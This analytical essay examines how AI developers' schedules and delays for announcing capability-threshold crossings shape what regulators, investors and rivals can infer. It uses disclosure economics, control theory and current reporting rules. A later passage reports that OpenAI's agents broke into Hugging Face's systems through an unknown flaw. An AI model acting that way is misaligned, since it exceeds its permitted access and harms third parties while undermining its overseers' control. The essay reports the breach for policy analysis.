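In the Brownian case, the variance of an observer's estimate rises by σ² each month without news, and news can reduce it by any amount at any time. Ball proves that a sender can produce any path of uncertainty in which the variance never rises faster than σ² a month by reporting exact values late. The delay required is the variance divided by σ². With σ² at 0.5, a developer that wanted to hold observers' uncertainty at a standard deviation of one point would report its level two months late. For a standard deviation of two points, it would report eight months late. To let uncertainty grow as fast as possible,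 it would stop reporting new values, and the delay would lengthen by a month every month.

Ball then asked which path the sender should choose. Suppose an investor wants to match funding to a developer's true level, while the developer wants to be funded as if its level were higher by a fixed amount. The developer cannot pay the investor for the extra funding, but it can promise fresher reports as long as the investor overpays and threaten to stop reporting otherwise. At first, the reports are old and the investor overpays a lot to get newer ones. The delay then shrinks, reaching zero on a definite date. After that, the investor keeps overpaying by a smaller, constant amount, because the level continues to change and he doesn't want to lose future reports.

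With no drift and a discount rate of r a month, Ball's solution implies a delay of

(e^(2rτ) − 1) / (2r) − τ

when τ months remain until the reports are up to date. At a discount rate of 5% a month, the delays are:

| Months until reports are up to date | Delay of the report (months) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 11.2 |
| 9 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 |

When σ² is 0.5, this schedule suits a developer that wants to be funded as if it were 5.8 points above its true level, provided the investor is uncertain enough at the start. A developer that wanted less than 3.2 extra points would have no reason to delay, because the threat to stop reporting would be enough.

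A shrinking delay can mislead an observer who doesn't know about it. In the first three months of the table, the delay falls by 5.6 months, so the reports cover 8.6 months of progress and the developer would look almost three times as fast as it really was.

Ball assumes that the receiver knows the drift, which here is the developer's speed. The drift may change over time, but only on a schedule that everyone knows from the start. The sender therefore hides only the random part of progress. With a six-month delay, Ball's receiver has a variance of 3.0 about the present level, which is the first term in the formula for the constant delay. An observer who also has to estimate the speed has a variance of 3.75.

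A receiver who did not know the speed could calculate it from the reports, because two exact values and their dates give the speed between them. So Ball's proof that a sender can produce any path of uncertainty applies to a developer's level when its speed is already public. It does not show that a developer can keep its speed uncertain in the same way.

A developer would gain more from hiding its speed than its capability level, because speed is more persistent. Ball finds that a sender with several hidden quantities should reveal the most persistent one last, because knowing it today helps the receiver most in the future. But the quantities in his model move independently, so the sender can report one and hide another. A developer can't do this with its level and speed, because any series of dated levels reveals both.

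### When a late message loses its value

Engineers who design event-triggered control systems want the timing of messages to reveal as much as possible. A sensor watches an unstable system and sends a message to a controller only when the controller's estimate is wrong by an agreed amount. If the message arrives without delay, the controller can calculate the size of the error from the agreed rule and the time, so the message needs only one bit to show whether the estimate is too high or too low. Threshold announcements similarly convey information through their timing.

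*Stabilizing a linear system using phone calls when time is information* (Khojasteh, Franceschetti and Ranade, 2018) considers messages with no content, like a telephone that rings but nobody answers. If there were no delay, a single ring could reveal the system's starting point exactly, because the sensor could use an agreed formula to turn the starting point into a waiting time before the ring. With random delays, the rings carry only a limited amount of information per second, whatever code the sensor uses.

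*The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2016) calculates how much delay an event-triggered system can tolerate. The controller is given the longest possible delay, γ, but not the actual one. Without correction, errors grow exponentially at a rate A, so an error of 1 becomes e^(At) after t seconds. As γ increases, a message's arrival gives a less precise estimate of when the sensor sent it, and therefore of how far the error has grown.

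In their worked case, A is 5 per second. Up to a delay of 0.086 seconds, timing supplies so much information that the messages need almost no content. Beyond that, the sensor has to send more bits. At

γ = ln 2 / A = 0.139 seconds,

the benefit of the timing exactly offsets the harm done by the delay. This is the time an error takes to double. Beyond it, the sensor has to send more data than if there were no delay and the timing carried no information. Messages sent at set times never have this advantage. In Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2017), in *Time-triggering versus event-triggering control over communication channels*, they always need at least the full data rate, however short the delay.

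Rings without content have a similar limit. When the delays are exponentially distributed, the controller can stabilise the system only if the average delay is less than about 1/(eA), which is 0.074 seconds in the same case. The two limits differ because one applies to the longest delay and the other to the average. In both cases, the allowed delay is shorter when the system changes faster, as it was for Ely's beep. With p* at 50%, Ely's longest delay is ln 2 / λ, the same formula as the earlier limit on the longest delay but with a different rate.

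Both limits concern the present state of a system whose errors multiply, which does not happen with a constant speed. As A approaches zero, ln 2 / A increases without limit, so the timing of old messages stays useful at any delay. A developer's speed is fixed in the Brownian model, so an observer who learns five years late that two crossings were eight months apart knows as much about the speed in that period as one who heard at once. Information about the developer's level does go out of date, because luck accumulates and errors in the estimated speed add up.

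Some measures of capability do grow exponentially, and for these the engineers' limit is a useful guide. One is the length of cybersecurity task that AI models can complete, which the AI Security Institute estimated was doubling every 4.7 months. If a developer made its announcements up to 4.7 months late, and observers did not know how late each one was, they could estimate its current task length only to within a factor of two. But they could still learn how quickly that length was doubling. Ten doublings would take 47 months, and the delays could change the measured time by at most 4.7 months, or 10%.

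## What batching and fixed schedules hide

A developer can also obscure the dates of its crossings by batching them, or announcing several at once. Suppose the developer in the running example announces its first crossing in month 10, makes its second in month 18 without announcing it, and announces the second and third together in month 24. Observers measuring from the first announcement still estimate its speed at 1.43 points a month, the same as if it had announced every crossing promptly.

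The batched announcement does not show when the developer reached the middle threshold of 20 points. It might have been in month 11, with slower progress afterward, or in month 23, with faster progress afterward. Observers who assume a constant speed would estimate month 17, give or take one month, but those who doubt that assumption cannot narrow the range.

Batching also weakens the evidence of acceleration. Observers can still compare the speed over the first ten months, 1.0 points a month, with the speed over the period the batch covers, 1.43. But the z-score for that difference is 1.5, compared with 1.8 for the difference between the first and last intervals under the prompt rule. If the developer had announced all three crossings in month 24, observers who knew it had started from zero would have known its average speed just as well, but with only one speed they could not have told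 whether progress had accelerated.

Batching hides acceleration only until the next batch. Suppose the developer's speed really does start at 0.77 points a month and rise by 0.04 points a month every month. The developer then reaches 10, 20 and 30 points in months 10, 18 and 24 (to the nearest month), as in the example, and 40, 50 and 60 points in months 29, 34 and 39. If it announced each crossing promptly, the z-score for acceleration would reach 2.5 in month 29. If it announces crossings in threes, observers see 30 points in the first 24 months and another 30 in the next 15, and the z-score reaches 3.3 in month 39. Batching therefore hides the acceleration for a little over nine months, and a regulator hears of the 40-point crossing equally late.

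When thresholds lie in different fields, announcing them in a batch also hides which was crossed first. According to METR's survey of safety policies, Microsoft's framework grades models as low, medium, high or critical in weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and autonomy. If a developer with such a framework announced that its best system had moved up a level in all three fields, the crossings could have happened in six different orders, and a rival could not tell which line of research had advanced first.

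### Reports on dates set in advance

A developer that batches its announcements still chooses when to make them, so observers can learn something from the timing. Under a fixed schedule, observers learn nothing from the date alone, only from how many new thresholds each report contains. The table applies three schedules to the running example. The last column gives the constant speeds that would produce the same reports without random variation.

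| Time between reports | Reports that contain crossings | Constant speeds that fit (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | One crossing in month 12, two in month 24 | 1.25 to 1.67 |
| 6 months | One each in months 12, 18 and 24 | 1.25 to 1.67 |
| 3 months | One each in months 12, 18 and 24 | None |

By month 24, the developer has passed 30 points but not 40, so if its speed is constant, that speed is at least 30/24, or 1.25, points per month and less than 40/24, or 1.67. Reporting every six months instead of every twelve does not narrow this range. It shows that the first crossing came after month 6, the second after month 12 and the third after month 18, but each of these again implies a speed below 1.67.

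Quarterly reports place the crossings in the same three months, but they also include an empty report in month 9. A developer with nothing to announce by then must have a speed below 10/9, or 1.11, points a month, which is too slow to reach 30 points by month 24. Observers can therefore conclude that the developer sped up or that luck played a part. In this example, more frequent reports add no information about average speed, but they reveal a change in pace that the slower schedules hide.

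Coarse reports can also make steady progress look like acceleration. The yearly reports show one crossing in the first year and two in the second, as if the speed had doubled. A developer with a steady speed of 1.5 would cross the thresholds at months 6.7, 13.3 and 20, and its yearly reports would show the same counts.

### Why the uncertainty shrinks

Every report puts two limits on a constant speed μ. Let T be the date of the latest report, P the time between reports, and d the spacing between thresholds. If the developer has passed aₙ points but not the next threshold, then

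aₙ/T ≤ μ < (aₙ + d)/T.

This range is d/T wide. The other limit comes from the latest crossing. If the report at T is the first to include it, the crossing happened after the previous report, at T − P, so

aₙ/T ≤ μ < aₙ/(T − P).

Once several reports have come out, this range is about μP/T wide.

The spacing between thresholds and the reporting period stay the same as the elapsed time T grows, so the uncertainty about speed shrinks in proportion to 1/T. With thresholds 10 points apart, the first range is 0.42 points a month wide after two years and 0.08 after ten.

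An observer who doesn't know when the developer was at zero has to estimate its speed from two reports. In the yearly case, the developer was between 10 and 20 points in month 12 and between 30 and 40 in month 24, so it gained 10 to 30 points in a year, or 0.83 to 2.5 points a month. This range is much wider than when the starting date is known, but it also narrows in proportion as the time between the two reports grows.

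The error from luck shrinks more slowly than the error from the schedule, in proportion to one over the square root of the elapsed time. Suppose an observer in month 24 thinks the developer is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 40 points. The schedule then adds an error of 0.12 to the estimated speed and luck adds 0.14, for a combined error of 0.19. Luck becomes the larger source of error after about 17 months. After ten years of yearly reports, the observer's total error would be 0.069, compared with 0.065 if every announcement had been prompt.

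### Spreading out thresholds and dates

For the uncertainty to stay the same, d and P must both grow in proportion to T. One way is to double them each time, so that the developer sets thresholds at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 points and reports in months 12, 24, 48, 96 and 192. The table shows the range of speeds that observers can infer if the true speed is a constant 1.25 and luck plays no part. The second and third columns show what happens when the developer spreads out only the thresholds or only the dates.

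| Month | Even thresholds, yearly reports | Doubling thresholds, yearly reports | Even thresholds, doubling dates | Both doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25–1.67 | 0.83–1.67 | 1.25–1.67 | 0.83–1.67 |
| 48 | 1.25–1.39 | 1.11–1.67 | 1.25–1.46 | 0.83–1.67 |
| 96 | 1.25–1.31 | 1.11–1.33 | 1.25–1.35 | 0.83–1.67 |

When the thresholds and the report dates both double, the developer's level doubles between one report and the next, so every report announces exactly one new threshold. Observers can predict this from the start, so they never learn more than they knew in month 12, that the speed lies within a factor of two. If only the thresholds double, the yearly reports date each crossing more and more precisely relative to the time elapsed. If only the dates double, observers can work out the speed from the number of crossings in each report.

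The drawback is that almost nobody outside the developer can act on the reports. The developer crosses 80 points in month 64 and reports it 32 months later, in month 96. It crosses 160 points in month 128 and reports it 64 months later, in month 192. The public hears nothing in the eight years between those reports. If the developer crosses a threshold the day after any report, the crossing stays secret for as long as the whole programme has lasted so far.

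A smaller multiple would keep observers better informed. If thresholds and dates grew by 20% each time, the report after month 96 would come in month 115, but observers would know the speed to within 20%.

Even the doubling scheme protects only a developer whose speed is roughly constant, because observers would soon notice acceleration. If the developer's level grew with the square of time, it would quadruple between reports, and each report would include two crossings instead of one. If its level doubled every year, the report in month 48 would include two crossings, the one in month 96 four, and the one in month 192 eight.

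### Hiding one event and hiding a rate

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in publishing statistics about private data. Under differential privacy, a publisher adds random noise to hide whether any one person's record is in the data. Adding or removing one record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε at 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so the result reveals almost nothing about a single record.

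Dwork, Naor, Pitassi and Rothblum (2010), in *Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, studied statistics that the publisher has to update repeatedly, such as a daily running count of flu cases at a clinic. The obvious method is to add fresh noise to each day's count. A case on the first day affects every later count, so over 1,024 days the noise has to hide that case's effect on 1,024 published numbers. With ε at 1, each count would be off by about 1,400.

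Their method needs far less noise. The clinic totals the cases for single days, successive pairs of days, groups of four, and so on up to the full 1,024 days, and adds noise once to each total. Each case counts toward only 11 totals, so each total needs noise of only about 16. The clinic can build the running count for any day from at most ten totals, with an error of up to about 49. In general, the error grows only as a power of the logarithm of the record's length. The same work proves that the error of any counter with this protection must grow at least as fast as the logarithm.

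If the clinic sees ten cases a day, it will have seen about 10,000 by the end. An error of 49 hides any single patient but still reveals the daily rate to within about half a per cent. Hiding whether the rate was ten a day or twenty would take noise of roughly 10,000, which would make the count useless. This follows from the definition. With ε at 0.1, changing one record alters the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.11, but changing a hundred can alter it by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

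Fixed schedules work in a similar way. Moving one crossing by a few weeks usually leaves every report unchanged, but changing the developer's speed moves all of its crossings, and eventually some report has to differ. The method itself would not help a developer, though, because a developer has perhaps three or ten crossings to report, not 10,000. An error of 49 would make its count meaningless, and publishing a false count would be untruthful. It has to rely on the length of the reporting period instead.

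American secrecy rules also cover collections that reveal more than their parts. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the items do not reveal individually. A list of threshold-crossing dates fits this description well, because it shows how fast capabilities moved from one level to the next, which no single date shows.

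The rule binds only people with a duty to protect the information, so it cannot stop a rival from compiling a list from press releases. A discloser can still apply the same test before publishing each new date by asking what readers could then infer from the whole list.

Observers can also learn more from announcement dates by combining them with other facts. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that before training a major model, companies should tell governments when they will start and finish, how much computing power they will use, and whether they expect the model to approach a risk threshold. Governments could then check these details against each other, because a given amount of computing power and data should produce a roughly predictable capability.

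Rivals could make the same calculation from any figures a company published. Belfield notes that companies may also fear that competitors will change their plans to beat an announced date. He proposes weighing that harm against the benefit to the public, and giving the most sensitive details only to trusted recipients such as the company's home government.

### Rules that set a date and rules that wait for an event

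The table lists the main scheduled and event-triggered rules under which developers already report. Some reports go to government offices that do not publish them, so a regulator can learn more from scheduled reporting than the public or a rival can.

| Rule | Type | Interval or deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Report | Scheduled | Every 3–6 months | The public, with redactions |
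| California, summary of risks from internal use | Scheduled | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule set by the developer | State Office of Emergency Services |
| EU Code of Practice, updated report on a developer's most capable models | Scheduled | At least every 6 months, with exceptions | EU AI Office |
| Anthropic, analysis of a single model | Event | On releasing a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal one poses significantly greater risks | The public |
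| California, transparency report | Event | Before releasing a new or modified model | The public |
| California, critical safety incident | Event | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, safety incident | Event | 72 hours | State government |
| EU AI Act, model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Event | 2 weeks | European Commission, which publishes a list of such models |
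| EU Code of Practice, serious incident | Event | 2–15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office |

Most of the event-triggered rules respond to releases and accidents, neither of which shows when a developer crossed a capability threshold. The European rule about computing power comes closer because it sets a numerical threshold and requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will. But there is only one such threshold, and it measures how much computing power went into a model, not what the model can do. Later notifications by the same developer show how often it trains very large models.

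Anthropic's rule for internal models comes closest to requiring prompt announcement of a threshold crossing. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that it is using an internal model whose risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. The rule covers risks from automated research and from a model acting against its developers' intentions. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that judgment, so if it publishes nothing, an observer can infer only that it had not reached that conclusion more than a month earlier.

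The regular Risk Reports are more like a fixed schedule. Each one discusses whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the thresholds in its policy, and covers the company's models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report used the full 30 days. It came out on the 14th and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). If Anthropic crossed a threshold on 16 July and relied only on the regular reports, the public might not hear of it until 14 February 2027, almost seven months later.

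Anthropic's scheduled August report also disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Readers learned of the model without a product launch, but they could tell only that it had arrived sometime in the period the report covered.

Anthropic used to tie this kind of reporting more closely to individual models. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks after it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it rewrote its policy and introduced the regular Risk Reports.

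Anthropic can choose when to report within the window of three to six months, so the timing may carry information that a truly fixed schedule would not. An early report could mean that it has news it wants to publish, and a late one that it would rather wait. California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers less choice. They may replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule, but they must specify that schedule in writing to the Office of Emergency Services (Mayer Brown, 2025).

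In the running example, quarterly reports ruled out a steady pace and half-yearly ones did not. If the quarterly summaries sent to the California office mentioned threshold crossings, the office might notice a change of speed that readers of half-yearly public reports would miss. But the law requires summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the office would learn of a crossing only if an assessment discussed it. California's public records law does not give outsiders access to the summaries.

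From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also batch information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed into an anonymised, aggregated yearly report, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Readers will learn roughly how many incidents there were in a year, but not their order or which developers were involved. Because there are only a few large developers, rivals may still be able to guess which ones if the total is small.

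The law's other public documents reveal dates more directly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that a developer must publish a transparency report, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, before it releases or modifies a frontier model. These reports give observers a date for every release, but a release can come well after a model crosses a threshold, as the record of OpenAI's High models showed. Developers must also review and update their safety frameworks every year, so observers can regularly check whether a threshold has changed.

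### When another rule supplies the date

A developer may report under several rules at once, and the rule with the shortest deadline determines how precisely observers can date an event. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to go public, so it also had to keep its prospectus current. Its policy includes a threshold for automated research, which it treats as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI could plausibly account for much of the increase.

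On 2 November Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner (2026) reports both statements in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and Playtech.ro (2026) gives the date of the first in *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The two filings place the determination within eight days. The next regular Risk Report was due between 14 November and 14 February, so by itself it could have dated the determination only to within several months.

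The filings give a precise date for Anthropic's decision but not for any change in its systems. Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had published a document saying it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, the announcement on 10 November came almost four months after the crossing, and using that date to calculate the speed of progress would measure when Anthropic changed its mind.

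Outside reviewers can reduce this kind of uncertainty because they see evidence that the public does not. Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, and it tells readers where it has made redactions. Otherwise, the reports rely largely on the company's own account, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out.

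A federal law could replace some of the state rules, but Congress had not passed one by mid-October 2026. Anthropic was then circulating a draft bill that would override certain state laws, including California's, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft combines the two kinds of rule. Independent evaluators would assess developers and their models periodically. If they found an imminent risk of one of the disasters listed in the bill, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. A dangerous system could therefore go unreported between assessments, and the date of a warning would depend partly on when the evaluators schedule their assessments.

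## Whether a discloser can keep to its own schedule

The date of a scheduled report is uninformative only if observers believe the developer would have waited for that date whatever happened. The developer sets the schedule before it knows what news it will have, and it will gain more from announcing some news immediately than from waiting for the next reporting date.

Suppose a developer reports every six months and needs to raise money halfway between two reports. Investors would value it at 100 if it has crossed the next threshold and at 60 if it has not, and they think both are equally likely. If they trust the schedule, they pay 80 in either case. A developer that has crossed could get 100 by announcing early. But if investors expect that, they will pay a silent developer only 60. Developers still raise 80 on average, so breaking the schedule gains them nothing on average, and each early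 announcement reveals when the developer crossed. If rivals' and regulators' reactions cost the developer 5, it ends up with 77.5 on average.

Before it knows what it will have to announce, the developer therefore wants someone to hold it to the schedule. Once it has crossed the threshold, it can get 95 by breaking the schedule and 80 by keeping it. It will wait only if a penalty or a loss of trust would reduce the 95 by more than 15. It faces the same temptation when competing for researchers who want to work for the leader.

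Exceptions to the schedule also make silence informative. Suppose a fast developer has a 60% chance of crossing a threshold in the three months after a report, a slow one has a 20% chance, and observers think each type equally likely. If developers always keep to the schedule, three months without an announcement leave the probability that a given developer is fast at 50%. If developers announce half of such crossings early, three quiet months lower it to 44%, and if they announce all of them early, to 33%. An early announcement raises it to 75%, however rare such announcements are. So once a developer has broken its schedule, each later quiet period is some evidence that it is slow.

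### Outside news

Events at other companies can make it harder for a company to stay silent. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) offers an explanation of why companies in the same industry tend to issue earnings warnings at about the same time, and sooner when the market is doing badly. Good news does not cluster like this. The warnings cluster partly because companies in one industry tend to do well or badly together, and partly because managers choose when to speak.

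In the earlier example based on Dye's model, where values ran from 0 to 100, investors priced a silent company at about 24, so a manager who knew her company was worth 20 said nothing. Now suppose bad news convinces investors that no company in the industry is worth more than 80. The price of a silent company falls to about 19, and the manager does better by proving that hers is worth 20. Every manager hiding a value between 19 and 24 has the same reason to speak, so several announcements come out together. Good news raises the price of silent companies, so managers can keep hiding modest results.

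Managers also hold back before outside news that they expect. Suppose a manager can prove a value of 30, and news due tomorrow will not change that figure but will move the price of silent companies. If the news is good, investors will value a silent company at 40. If it is bad, she can still disclose and get 30. With even odds, waiting gives her an average of 35 from tomorrow on, in exchange for one day at 24 instead of 30. Disclosing today would give up the chance of 40, because she cannot take the disclosure back. Acharya explains in a summary of the work that the result can be a blackout, in which companies volunteer nothing until the public news arrives. The clustering of bad news depends on managers having been free to speak beforehand.

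In the model Back, Carlin and colleagues (2023) develop in *American Disclosure Options*, every disclosure is good news, but one that is only moderately good leads related companies to disclose too. They also present evidence that companies time their earnings announcements strategically.

A rival's announcement can lead an AI developer that wants to look advanced either to wait or to make its own announcement at once. If investors conclude that the threshold is easier to reach than they thought, they will think better of the silent developer too, and it can wait. If they care mainly about who is ahead, they will think less of it, and it has a reason to respond at once. Either way, the timing of its announcement depends partly on the rival's progress. If the developer in the running example had held back its month-18 crossing until a rival's announcement in month 22, its next announcement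 in month 24 would have followed two months later instead of six, and observers would have calculated a speed three times too high for that interval.

### Why later news can look better

A developer may also gain by disclosing later than it could. Guttman and colleagues found that investors read later disclosures more favourably when a manager has more than one thing to reveal. In their model, two facts affect a company's value, such as its revenues and its costs. In each of two periods, the manager has the same chance of learning any fact he does not yet know. He can prove any fact he discloses, but he cannot prove that he doesn't know a fact, and investors cannot see when he learned what he discloses.

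Suppose this chance is 50% and the company is worth the average of the two numbers. By the second period the manager has disclosed only one of them, an excellent 90. Investors take this as a good sign for the other number, which they think could be anywhere from 40 to 100.

If he disclosed the 90 in the first period, he has had two chances to learn the other number, so there is a 75% chance that he has learned it. He discloses it if it is above 60 and hides it if it is below. If he stays silent, investors think there is an even chance that he is hiding it. They expect the missing number to be 60 on average and value the company at 75.

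If he disclosed the 90 in the second period, he must have learned it only then, since he would have announced such a good number at once. So if he already knew the other number in the first period, it was the only one he had. If he would have disclosed a lone number of 45 or more, his silence in the first period rules out that he already knew a number between 45 and about 60. Such numbers are below what investors expect, so excluding them raises the average. The chance that he is hiding something falls to 35%, investors expect the missing number to be 62.5, and the company's price is 76.2.

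The later date has a small advantage here, and in the general model it is certain to have one only when the disclosed number is high enough.

The early discloser does better at first. Just after he reveals the 90 in the first period, investors value the company at 77.4. The price then falls to 75 because investors grow more suspicious about the other number as he has more time to learn it. Guttman and colleagues therefore expect earlier disclosure from managers who care most about the current price, such as those who are about to issue shares or debt, run a company that may soon be taken over, or expect to leave.

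A developer with thresholds in two fields faces a similar choice. If it breaks its schedule to announce a crossing in cybersecurity, observers may wonder what it knows about biology, and their suspicion will grow until it reports on biology too. If it follows a schedule that everyone trusts, it doesn't choose either date, so investors can't infer anything from the order of the announcements.

### One delayed report or a slow trickle

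A developer that promises a full report later is asking observers to wait for it. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies when such a promise works. In its model, a receiver decides when to take an irreversible step, and a sender who wants her to wait controls the tests that inform her. One example is a drug company trying to delay a recall by the US Food and Drug Administration. The sender can always commit to the design of his current test, and the paper examines what changes if he can also commit to future tests.

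Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer has crossed a threshold. Permanent limits would give her a payoff of 1 if it has and −1 if it has not, so imposing them now has an expected payoff of 0.2. She can also wait one period, and she values next period's payoffs at 90% of today's.

If the developer can commit to telling the whole truth next period, she will wait and impose limits only if it has crossed the threshold. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to her today.

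Without that commitment, a developer that never wants limits will break its promise and, in the next period, choose the test that leads to limits as rarely as possible. This test has a 20% overall chance of revealing a crossing and otherwise lowers her estimate to 50%, where she is just willing to hold off. The prospect of this test is worth only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to her, less than the 0.2 she gets by acting now. To stop her, the developer has to run the test immediately and accept a 20% chance of limits in the first period. Orlov and colleagues call this pipetting, because the sender releases information in drops, each just large enough to prevent action.

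A developer that opposed all limits but could commit in advance would also promise less than full disclosure. It would promise a test next period with a 22% chance of revealing that a threshold has been crossed, just enough to make waiting worth 0.2 to the regulator. This would replace a 20% chance of limits now with a 22% chance one period later, which benefits the developer if it cares more about delay than the regulator does.

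A developer can credibly promise full disclosure without a binding commitment if it and the regulator mostly agree. If the developer accepts limits once it has crossed the threshold, but would like them a little later, it has no reason to deceive the regulator when the time comes. The regulator can therefore wait for the report, and benefits from it. When the conflict is large, only the developer gains from its control of information. In the full model, which has no final period and where both sides can see the value of acting change, the developer may release small pieces of information for a while until the regulator becomes doubtful enough to wait for full disclosure. The same behaviour remains an equilibrium if the developer knows the truth from the start but can still run credible tests.

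A sender who wants the receiver to act early does much worse if it can't commit to a disclosure schedule. Suppose an investor is nearly ready to fund a developer. The developer is tempted to release a little more news to secure the funding. The investor foresees this and waits for the news, which makes the developer want to release it even sooner, until it discloses everything at once. Orlov and colleagues show that such a sender can end up worse off than if it couldn't disclose anything. Developers seeking investment therefore have the most trouble keeping to a schedule, because investors can expect them to disclose early.

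*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* is more hopeful about commitment. It proves that, for a wide class of problems in which someone decides when to stop and act, a sender can do as well without long-term commitment as with it, provided he releases information gradually instead of saving it for a sudden revelation. He cannot take information back, and the more the receiver knows, the better she can do by acting at once, so he must keep giving her enough to make waiting worthwhile. This limits his later choices. But the proof does not cover senders with limited commitment when the underlying facts change at random, as a developer's level does. Gradual release would also give observers more dates to use.

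### What breaks a schedule from outside

Even if a developer never chooses to depart from its schedule, a leak may reveal a threshold crossing early. Suppose each unannounced crossing has a 5% chance of leaking each month. If the developer reports every six months, a crossing stays unannounced for three months on average, and about 86% of crossings would reach their scheduled report without leaking. The chance that ten in a row would do so is about 21%.

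Accidents can force disclosure faster than leaks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim spoke first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, and said that it had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI later gave the dates of its own discovery in a technical report. The events relevant to outsiders' knowledge of OpenAI's models were:

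| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI says that one of them was a research prototype it never meant to release |
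| 7 August | OpenAI says Astra may have reached Critical |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports on the attack |
| 1 September | OpenAI says Astra has reached Critical and will be released soon |

OpenAI went public two days after first noticing the activity. In that statement, OpenAI (2026) had to explain which models were responsible, and so revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model at the time. No threshold crossing or product launch had required it to disclose this.

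After its first forced statement, OpenAI had to make others. Readers could easily have assumed that the unreleased model was its next product, so a week later the company said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in the break-in. On 7 August it added that Astra had not been involved. By then, outsiders could infer that OpenAI had at least two unreleased models stronger than Sol. The company had deactivated one of them, but its existence still showed how far OpenAI's research had advanced by mid-July.

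The incident also casts doubt on the date of the Critical crossing. The attacking models reached the internet by finding and using a previously unknown flaw, an ability included in OpenAI's definition of Critical. That does not show that the prototype met the definition, which requires such attacks on many hardened systems, and Sol also took part in the break-in. OpenAI had not designated the prototype Critical, since it called Astra the first model to receive that label. But if the prototype had crossed the threshold by 13 July, the interval from OpenAI's High date in February would be 158 days instead of 183, and the calculated speed would be 16% higher.

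It is harder to judge whether the incident also hastened the statement about Astra. OpenAI published the statement the day after reaching its conclusion, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had told Axios first. On 18 August OpenAI named the incident and the evidence about Astra as separate developments that had together made its work on safeguards more urgent. After July, OpenAI had a stronger reason to speak early, because keeping quiet about a second dangerous model would have risked much worse publicity if the news had come out. But its own framework also required it to slow work on Astra, which would have been difficult to explain without giving the reason.

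Outside pressure also produced exact dates. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details and that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. The August report gave the dates as 11 to 13 July.

The September statement shows how a product launch can set the date of a disclosure. OpenAI cannot release a Critical model without the safeguards its framework requires, so it had to explain Astra's status before the model came out. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company announced the designation together with its plan to release Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defense as a crucial source of revenue, so the company also had a commercial interest in the subject. A Critical label warns the public, but it also shows those customers how capable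 the product is.

Legal duties to report incidents, with deadlines of one day to about two weeks, would override a half-yearly schedule in the same way. A developer can limit the damage by keeping the incident report separate from any statement about thresholds. OpenAI's experience suggests that this is hard when readers need to know which model caused the harm.

### Holding the developer to its schedule

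A developer could publish its reporting rule in advance, with a list of permitted exceptions such as accidents and legal duties. It would also have to report when it had nothing new, since otherwise the mere existence of a report would reveal a threshold crossing. Everyone would then learn how fast it was progressing, but only as precisely as the schedule allows. Outsiders could tell if the developer broke the rule by announcing early, but could not easily tell if it left a crossing out of a report, so they would have to trust its honesty.

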